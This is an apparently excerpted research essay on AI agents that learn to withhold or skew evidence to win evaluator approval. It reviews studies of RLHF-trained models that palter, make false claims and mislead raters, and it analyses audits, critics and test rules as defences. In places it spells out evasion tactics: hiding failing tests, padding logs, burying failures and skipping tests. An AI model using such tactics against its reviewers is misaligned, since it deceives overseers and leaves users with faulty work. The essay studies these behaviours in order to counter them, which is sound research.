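| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.2 |
| Installs it and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |

Training on the evaluator's choices favours hiding errors, though the agent never writes anything false. If she suspected a hidden failure more than half the time, she would value silence at less than −1 and would rate visible errors higher.

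In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves no trace in the default log. The agent can request a detailed log that proves success, but the rater dislikes reading it. Suppose success is worth 1 to her, reading the detailed log subtracts 0.3, and she thinks a silent log means success only half the time. She then values a silent log at 0.5 and a documented success at 0.7. The agent learns to request the detailed log every time, which wastes 0.3 of real value whenever the installation succeeds.

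In both examples the rater is wrong about the agent's policy. If she knew that it always hid errors, she would value silence at −2, and hiding errors would look as bad as it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that, in general, apparent and true value are equal for an ideal Bayesian rater who knows the exact policy. This also follows from the earlier result on linear rewards, because her estimate of a run's value is linear in her beliefs. The agent does hide evidence selectively in these examples, but its whole gain comes from the rater's error, and the persuasion value doesn't limit that gain. The paper's experiments used simulated raters in these small environments, so they check the mathematics but don't show what a language model learns.

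### An assistant that shares the evaluator's goal

In almost the same situation, an agent that shares the user's goal does best by revealing its errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants whose reward is the user's payoff, although only the user knows exactly what she wants. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The user can then do nothing or run an experiment, which gains her 1 if CUDA works and loses her 2 if it doesn't.

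Without a log, running the experiment would give her −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets zero. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. Since the assistant's reward is her payoff, it switches logging on.

Suppose only the reward changed, so that the assistant earned 1 whenever she ran the experiment. Her bar would be 2/3 and her prior 0.5, so the persuasion value would be 0.75, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. The assistant would report success after every success and half of the failures, and her average payoff would fall back to zero.

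Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no information of its own never needs to withhold evidence to achieve the best joint result. If the assistant knows something the user doesn't, withholding evidence can help her. In another of their examples, a user asks which versions of CUDA she can install, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list she sees. She then picks a version that works, even if she assumes the list is complete.

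Omission can also help a user who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth nothing. A full manual lists the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting. In their model, the user chooses the better setting more reliably when more is at stake. For one level of reliability, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she sometimes picks the worse setting when she learns that the difference is only 1. An auditor who only counted omissions would therefore mark down some assistants that were acting in the user's interest.

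### Shopping assistants trained on satisfaction

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from language models trained as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer saw at most their prices. The customer asked for a particular feature and chose one product or none. The customer then compared the service with that in another conversation, before learning whether the purchase was suitable.

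Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customers and supplied the preferences, so "human feedback" here means a model's imitation of it. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 comparisons for each type of task. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one scored 1. During the Llama-2 assistant's training, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

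*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, looked at how the trained assistants produced this result. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The team used OpenAI's o3-mini to label each response for empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering. The labelling prompt defined paltering as technically true statements that intentionally leave out key context, although o3-mini had only the text to judge intention from.

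The paper's example of paltering involves a customer who needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Two products, at $363 and $302, have the filter. A third costs $268, and its listing has no information about the filter. Before training, the assistant named both suitable products and pointed out that the $302 one was cheaper. After training, it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and mentioned the $302 one without saying that it had the filter. The recommendation is literally true but omits the information about the filter that the customer needs. However, the response also calls the $268 model popular with customers, which nothing in the assistant's information supports, so even this example combines selective evidence with an unsupported claim.

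Liang and colleagues fitted a linear regression of utility on the four labels to estimate how much each form of bullshit affected customers. The coefficient for paltering is the expected difference in utility between responses with and without that label when the other three labels are the same.

| Label | Coefficient before training | Coefficient after training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
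| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The shift from −0.49 to −0.89 is large on a utility scale from −1 to 1, and much larger than the standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08. Paltering also became more frequent. However, the coefficients are associations, because paltering was not assigned to responses at random. An assistant may palter most when no product suits the customer, and part of the lower utility would then come from the products on offer.

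The labels are also uncertain. In a check with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each label for each of 30 scenarios. They agreed about paltering only slightly more than chance, with a score of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. o3-mini matched their majority verdict on paltering in 70 percent of scenarios, and it always matched when at least eight of the ten people agreed. The scenarios came from a different set of conversations, so the check didn't directly test the labels behind the shopping regression.

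Outright false claims also increased. Liang and colleagues controlled what information Llama-3-8B had about whether the cheapest product had the required feature, and recorded how often the model said that the product did.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
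| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A rational customer who knew these rates would stop relying on the assistant. If she starts out thinking the feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the assistant's claim that it is present should raise her probability to 0.88 before training but only to 0.59 afterward. The simulated customers still gave higher ratings, so their errors account for at least part of the reward. *Machine Bullshit* therefore provides evidence of selection, falsehood and evaluator error together, so we can't tell from it how much reward the assistant could have earned by selection alone.

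The false claims don't seem to come from ignorance. Liang and colleagues estimated what each assistant believed by asking it directly about a feature and measuring the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Training weakened the link between those beliefs and what the assistant told the customer much more than it reduced the beliefs' accuracy.

### Earlier evidence from human evaluators

In the best-known experiment with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs. In the question task, the reward came from a model that imitated human judgements. They tried two versions of this reward model, one trained on judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses.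 In the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five hired evaluators then judged answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten hired students judged programs, with ten minutes per program. Each task had 250 questions. Training barely changed correctness, but approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for answers and by 14.3 points for programs. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers after training.

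| Source of the reward for answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Selective presentation could in principle raise approval even if evaluators reason correctly, as the prosecutor's investigation did. But in the first of these experiments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent. They were choosing between two answers and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. A coin toss would have been wrong only half the time, and a rational evaluator who knew how the model argued could always do at least that well, so these evaluators must have been misreading the arguments. With the general reward, the error rate rose to 48.2 percent, which is below half, so it doesn't establish whether those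 evaluators misread the arguments too.

Evaluators' average beliefs can't settle the question either. Evaluators stated their confidence in each output, but Wen and colleagues designed the programming bonuses to discourage answers of 50 percent, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

Judging by the evaluators' comments, the trained question-answering model cherry-picked evidence, but it also invented some and built arguments on subtle fallacies. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. As in the shopping experiments, selective evidence is mixed with false statements and evaluator error, and the comments don't show how often each occurred. Cheng and You's small sender, trained to sway a model judge, adds little evidence about selection because nobody checked its arguments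 for false statements.

### A judge that couldn't see the requirements

An evaluator can go wrong even when nobody is trying to influence it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak varied what a judge model could see while keeping its instructions the same. In one case, a system had retrieved three passages and then told a user that they didn't contain enough information to estimate the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only the answer, but when it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

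In the main experiment, the model that had written a response received the judge's reports on it and then revised it. The task was to follow instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. Before revision, the 1,080 responses met 84 percent of their 1,664 requirements.

| What the responding model received | Requirements fixed | Requirements broken | Met after revision |
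|---|---|---|---|
| A report from a judge that saw only the response | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| A bare request to revise | 98 | 56 | 87% |

The responding model could still see the requirements in both cases, so the damage came from the judge's reports. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly flagged 185, and the others broke as a side effect of edits meant to fix something else. In a follow-up run, the judge saw the user's request with the requirements removed, as might happen if they were in a system prompt the judge never received. The share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points, a smaller drop than in the main experiment.

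The order reversed on arithmetic problems. A bare request to revise lowered the share of correct solutions by 19 percentage points, while reports from a judge that hadn't seen the problem lowered it by about 4. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its text against an instruction by rereading it, but has no similar way to check a finished calculation, so it changes correct answers when asked to revise.

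All three authors work at a company called Hosho. Before running the experiments, they recorded 83 specific predictions in a private repository rather than a public register. They tested 81 of them, and 32 met the standard they had set.

The results show that missing evidence caused the judge to make errors. They don't show strategic intent, because no model was trained on the judge's verdicts or rewarded for its approval, and the experimenters chose what the judge saw. A policy that was rewarded for the judge's approval and controlled whether the judge saw the retrieved passages would have an incentive to leave them out, but the experiment didn't test whether training would teach it to do so.

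### What developers could report about their own models

The trained models in *Machine Bullshit* and in Wen and colleagues' experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026. System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, could fill this gap. *When Your AIs Deceive You* cites OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, which describes cases where the model knowingly gave users incorrect information or left out important information. The card puts both behaviors in one category, so its finding doesn't separate falsehood from selective omission. It also doesn't give a rate of omission in the model's reports on its own work.

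Every summary leaves something out, so even a precise omission rate would need a comparison to show that a model reports selectively. A developer could check the complete logs of coding tasks against the model's final reports and count how many failing and passing test results the reports omit. Suppose the logs contain 100 of each. Reports that omit 90 failures and only 20 passes are skewed towards good news, whereas reports that omit 90 of each may just be short. Making the same count before and after training on evaluators' approval would show whether the training had increased the difference between the two omission rates.

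## Changing the reward or the evidence rules to reduce the gain

A designer can reduce the coding agent's gain by changing what earns it a reward or by limiting its control over the evidence. The table shows the effect of several remedies, assuming that the reviewer is rational, her prior of 0.4 is correct and some test can distinguish correct changes from faulty ones without error. The payoffs exclude the cost of audits, tests and extra models.

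| Remedy | Agent's best reward | Gain over full disclosure | Reviewer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reward her stated probability | 0.40 | 0 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Raise the bar from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Audit a random quarter of all changes | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Audit half of the changes with passing evidence | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Require the integration tests | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
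| Add a critic that earns 1 per rejection | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

### Rewarding the stated probability

If the agent's reward is the reviewer's stated probability that a change is correct, the agent gains nothing by presenting evidence selectively, as proved earlier. A rating on a fine enough scale has nearly the same effect. But this reward also gives the agent no reason to run tests that take effort, and without those tests the reviewer rejects every change.

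A small convex term gives the agent a reason to inform the evaluator. If the reward is 0.9p + 0.1p², where p is her stated probability, the agent still earns 0.4 by disclosing everything but earns 0.376 by staying silent. It will then run the tests as long as the effort they require offsets less than 0.024 of reward. A larger convex term would justify tests that require more effort.

This remedy takes the rater more time, because she has to state a careful probability instead of just clicking. It also doesn't correct her mistakes, so an agent that can make her too confident in faulty work still gains by doing so.

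### A stricter bar

If the evidence is already fixed, the reviewer's best bar is 0.8. But the agent chooses its evidence to suit her bar, so she can do better by committing to a higher one. At any bar b of 0.8 or more, the agent gets 0.4/b of its changes approved, and the reviewer's average payoff is 2 − 1.6/b. Raising the bar from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the share approved from 0.50 to 0.42 and raises her payoff from zero to 0.32.

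The evaluator has to keep her promise even when breaking it would benefit her. If a report leaves her 90 percent sure that a change is correct, she must reject the change, although approving it would be worth 0.5 to her on average. If the agent expects her to give in, it will go back to evidence that leaves her only 80 percent sure. In the earlier example, where reading a log reduced her payoff by 0.2, she got the same 0.32 without a promise, because reading the log was her best choice whenever she was between 20 and 95 percent sure.

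In training, the designer can make the promise for her by rewarding the agent only when her stated probability is at least 0.95, while she continues to merge anything above 0.8. This holds the agent to the stricter standard without making her turn down work she wants.

The bar must stay below the highest probability that honestly reported evidence can produce. With the earlier test suite, which passes 90 percent of correct changes and 10 percent of faulty ones, a pass raises her probability that a change is correct to only 0.857. With a bar of 0.95, she would reject every change and gain nothing. With a bar of 0.85, she gains about 0.11, close to the 0.12 she would get if the agent always reported the suite's result. A strict reward threshold causes a similar problem in training, because the agent gets no reward for good work that it can't prove, and it may learn to avoid such tasks.

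### Audits

Suppose the reviewer fully investigates a random share r of changes before she gives her verdict. She approves an investigated change exactly when it is correct, whatever the agent reported. The agent can still use its best rule for the other changes. Its average reward is therefore 0.4r + 0.5(1 − r), and its gain over full disclosure is 0.1(1 − r). The reviewer's average payoff rises from zero to 0.4r, so investigating a change is worthwhile if the effort lowers her payoff by less than 0.4.

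She gains twice as much per audit if she audits only changes with passing evidence. Half of all changes have passing evidence, and one in five of those is faulty, so each audit saves her 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average. Auditing a change with failing evidence saves her nothing, because she would reject it anyway and the agent's best rule never gives a correct change failing evidence. A few such audits are still useful for checking that the agent is following that rule.

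Audits also reduce the gain when the evaluator reasons badly. If a frozen grader takes any passing report as proof, the agent gains 0.6, and auditing a random share r of cases reduces this to 0.6(1 − r). The audit results can also be used to retrain a grader whose assumptions about the agent are out of date.

Adding a penalty makes each audit a stronger deterrent. Suppose the reviewer audits one in ten changes with passing evidence, and the agent loses P whenever an audit finds a fault. Showing passing evidence for a faulty change then earns 0.9 − 0.1P on average, so the agent loses by doing it if P is above 9. But too large a penalty also discourages honest reports. If the agent's best evidence is a pass from the imperfect suite, one in seven of the changes it puts forward in good faith will be faulty, and with a penalty above 69 it would do better to report no passes at all.

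### Penalties for withholding

The audit penalty punishes all faulty work, including honest mistakes. A designer might prefer to penalise only an agent that saw a failing test and left it out of its report. This requires a record that the agent doesn't control, such as a log kept by the software that runs its commands. If comparing the log with the report exposes one withheld failure in four before the verdict, hiding a failure earns 0.75 − 0.25P on average, so the penalty P must exceed 3 to deter this. Without a log, no penalty is large enough, because the agent is never penalised for hiding a failure.

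Even with perfect detection of withheld results, the agent can avoid the penalty by not running a test at all. For example, it can run the unit tests, report them in full and skip the integration tests, which earns it 0.5 with no penalty. Penalising concealment alone can therefore teach the agent to skip tests. This is worse than concealment in one respect, because the log no longer contains a failing result that someone could find. The penalty works only alongside a rule about which tests the agent must run.

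### Choosing the tests and requiring complete logs

The agent chooses which tests to run and which results to show. A rule that requires complete logs removes only the second choice, so the agent can still earn 0.5 by running only the unit tests and submitting the complete log. If the reviewer chooses the tests and the software sends her the results directly, the agent loses both choices.

The evaluator doesn't need to run every test. In the earlier example, a correct change passes all ten of its tests and a faulty one passes each with probability one half. The table shows what happens if she runs a random sample of the ten and approves only when every sampled test passes and that result is enough to convince her.

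| Tests drawn | Approved | Faulty and approved | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.419 | 0.019 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.001 | 0.40 |

Two passes leave her only 73 percent sure, so she rejects everything. Five passes already give her most of what ten would.

Even when the logs are complete, the agent can influence a reviewer who doesn't have time to read them in full. Suppose a faulty change fails exactly one test, and the reviewer reads 20 results picked at random. If the log has only 20 results, she catches every faulty change. If the agent adds 180 trivial tests that always pass, she catches one in ten. She would then reject everything if she noticed the padding, and approve 94 percent of all changes if she didn't. The agent can also put the failure on the last page, or open with a summary that mentions only the passes. Software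 can prevent these tactics by listing failures first, capping the number of tests the agent may add, and writing the summary from the raw results. The agent still controls the code itself, which it can write to suit the tests.

### Widening the tests

An agent that knows which tests the reviewer will run can make faulty code pass them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem between evaluators who design benchmarks and developers who build models. The developer puts training effort into whatever it expects the evaluator to test. It doesn't select evidence, but the evaluator has the same problem as a reviewer whose tests the agent has come to know.

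Truong and colleagues study an evaluator who doesn't know every task that matters. They prove that a fixed, published set of tests can't guarantee the best model for society, because the set may omit a task that matters and the developer has no reason to work on it. A random draw from a private set does better, because the developer has to prepare for every task it suspects might be in the set, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The method therefore depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows.

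One randomly drawn task gives a very noisy score. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but it also reveals more of the secret, because the developer learns from every task it sees. In the model, the bound on the harm to the evaluator grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number that exist. With 400 tasks, the bound reaches half of its maximum after 40 rounds if the evaluator reveals ten tasks a round, and after 400 rounds if it reveals one.

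The evaluator can keep the harm from growing only by finding out what its tests miss, for example from users' reports of failures, and shifting the tests towards those gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks built from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions, and an evaluator that at first knew of tasks involving only four of the eight underlying skills. Over 200 rounds, the harm kept growing when the evaluator never changed its tests. When it shifted its mix of tests by 10 or 20 percent a round, the harm peaked and then fell. They also give a rule of thumb for how many tasks to reveal. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the evaluator shifts a tenth of its mix each round, the rule gives three or four tasks.

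With private tests, scores vary more and outsiders can't check how the evaluator reached them. Evaluators are also slow to add new tests. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. In their simulation, the evaluator did worst when it revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

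### Adding a second reporter

A designer can let another model report on the same change instead of restricting the agent. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the courtroom theory to several senders who choose their investigations at the same time. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it.

When senders compete, a set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be an equilibrium if and only if every sender's reward curve equals its own concave closure at each of those posteriors. If a sender's curve lies below its closure at one of them, that sender would gain by adding evidence that splits the posterior into more extreme ones.

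The coding agent's curve touches its closure at 0 and at every posterior from 0.8 upwards. A second agent that also earns 1 per approval has the same curve, so adding it rules out none of these posteriors. The two agents can keep the original rule, which gets 500 of every thousand changes approved, and neither gains by revealing more. Adding ten more such agents wouldn't change this.

Adding a critic that earns 1 per rejection leads to full disclosure. When the reviewer is at least 80 percent sure, but not certain, that changes are correct, the critic gains by revealing which ones are faulty. The critic's curve therefore touches its closure only at posteriors below 0.8 and at 1. Both reporters' curves touch their closures only at posteriors 0 and 1, so the reviewer learns whether each change is correct. The approval rate falls to 0.4, and the reviewer's payoff rises to 0.4.

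When there are at least two senders, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, even if every sender would prefer to reveal nothing, because no sender can undo what another has revealed. But when one equilibrium reveals more than another, every sender does at least as well in the less informative one. Two agents with the same interests are therefore likely to settle on the equilibrium that reveals less. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) used neural networks to search for approximate equilibria, and found some that were better than full disclosure for at least one party and worse for none.

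Giving the agent and a critic opposed rewards doesn't always lead them to reveal evidence. If the agent's reward is the reviewer's stated probability p and the critic's is 1 − p, both rewards are linear in p, so neither gains on average by revealing anything. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that every outcome is then an equilibrium, including the one where both stay silent. A designer who wants a critic to expose faults should therefore not make both rewards linear in the reviewer's belief.

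Their results also assume that producing evidence takes no resources, that no sender starts with private information, and that each sender can run any investigation, including one that builds on another sender's results. They assume that the receiver can absorb everything she sees, which rules out the padded log. A critic that can't find the faults is also useless. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies other communication games in which a receiver can be worse off with more senders or better outside information, because the senders respond by revealing less.

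Some experimental evidence supports using opposed reporters. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one human sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The pair revealed more in total than the single sender did.

Agents can also compete by proposing different changes instead of giving different reports on the same one. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that when each sender wants the receiver to choose its own proposal, senders disclose more as their number grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes a result by Boleslavsky and Cotton that a receiver who can accept only one of two proposals gets more disclosure than one who can accept both. In many cases, the better information is worth more to her than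 the proposal she has to give up. A reviewer could apply this result by asking two agents for the same fix and merging only one.

### When misaligned reporters add up to an aligned one

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition under which a user does as well with several misaligned models as with one that shares her goals. The condition is that her payoff equals a weighted sum of the models' payoffs, with no negative weights, plus a constant. When the weights add up to 1, her payoff, apart from the constant, lies in the *convex hull* of the models' payoffs, which is the set of their weighted averages. They use ε for the largest mismatch between her payoff and the weighted sum plus the constant, over all actions and states.

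The agent and the critic that earns 1 per rejection fail this condition. Neither cares whether a change is correct, so no weighted sum of their payoffs can equal 1 for approving correct work and −4 for approving faulty work. They still produce full disclosure by Gentzkow and Kamenica's test, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A critic that loses 1 for every faulty approval does satisfy it:

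| Outcome | Reviewer | Agent | Critic | Agent + 5 × critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a correct change | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approves a faulty change | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first of Collina and colleagues' three main results assumes that the user hears every model and that any one of them could lead her to her best action. She then gets within 2ε of her best possible payoff in every equilibrium. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching to complete openness. Openness leads to the same decisions whichever model adopts it, so the weighted sum of the models' payoffs can't be higher under openness than in equilibrium. That sum equals the user's own payoff, up to ε. In the example, the agent's original rule earns the agent 0.5 and the critic −0.1, for a weighted sum of zero. Under openness they earn 0.4 and 0, for a weighted sum of 0.4. The critic gains by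 switching, so the original rule can't be part of an equilibrium.

The second result covers a user who states her honest estimates in each round of conversation and sometimes picks an action that isn't quite the best. The models need to give her only approximate knowledge, but her information and theirs must also overlap in a particular way. The guarantee is very weak in practice, because even with two actions and no mismatch, the formula requires more than 10¹⁹ rounds of conversation to ensure that she loses no more than half of the payoff scale. Real conversations may go much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

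In the third result, the user tests all the models and then relies on the one that serves her best. In every equilibrium she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, whatever the distribution of information. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) had already found that two senders are enough for full information when the receiver listens to only one. Collina and colleagues explain that the earlier result depends on senders being unsure of each other's goals and on each having some chance of being perfectly aligned.

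All three results require the models to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give a courtroom example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each choose evidence without accounting for the other, and the judge gets 5/3 when she could have got 2. The reviewer can lose out in the same way. An agent trained alone learns its original rule. A critic trained alone learns to say nothing, because the reviewer rejects everything by default and a critic penalised for faulty approvals can't improve on that. If the reviewer then reads both reports, her payoff is still zero. A designer therefore has to train the two reporters together.

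Their experiments test the condition and the equilibria separately. For the condition, they had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, treated those scores as the user's preferences, and produced 100 imperfect models by rewording the prompt. A second test used people's average film ratings as the preferences. The best weighted combination of all 100 models had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than that of the best single model on ethics, and more than 70 percent lower on films. On films, a simple average did worse than the best single model.

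These figures are encouraging, but they are averages, and the theorems require a small error in the worst case. The 100 models were also made by rewording one prompt, which produces much milder misalignment than rewarding approvals would. Collina and colleagues prove that the condition probably holds for a large group of models whose errors are independent and cancel out on average. But for the reviewer's payoffs, their formula requires about 25,000 models to bring her within 0.1 of her best payoff with 95 percent confidence. Models trained on similar data are also unlikely to err independently.

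To test the equilibria, they computed outcomes for small invented games and one based on the film data, with up to six senders. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and going from one sender to two significantly raised her payoff in most cases. No language model chose a strategy in these games, so the computations check the mathematics but not whether training would reach an equilibrium.

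### Matching the remedy to the evaluation

For code and other work that software can test, the designer should start by setting the required tests in advance and having the software report the results, with failures first. This takes little effort and removes most of the agent's choices about what evidence the evaluator sees. If the agent trains against the same tests for a long time, the designer also needs tests that are hidden from the agent, and someone has to keep looking for faults that none of the tests catch.

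Audits are the better choice when only an expert can tell whether work is good, as with a long research report. Most audits should go to work that the evaluator was about to approve. Audits are also the safest choice when nobody knows how well the evaluator reasons, because the other changes to the reward depend on her beliefs being roughly right. A stricter threshold for giving reward can supplement audits if the designer knows how convincing honest evidence can be.

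A critic is useful when faults, such as a flawed step in a proof, are hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points them out. The critic should lose reward when the evaluator approves faulty work, or gain reward when the evaluator rejects work, and it should train alongside the agent. A second copy of the agent with the same reward can't replace the critic.

If nobody acts on the evaluator's score, as with general ratings of chatbot answers, basing the reward on a stated probability or a fine-grained score may be enough. Once someone uses the score to decide what to merge or publish, the designer also has to give the policy a reason to produce evidence.
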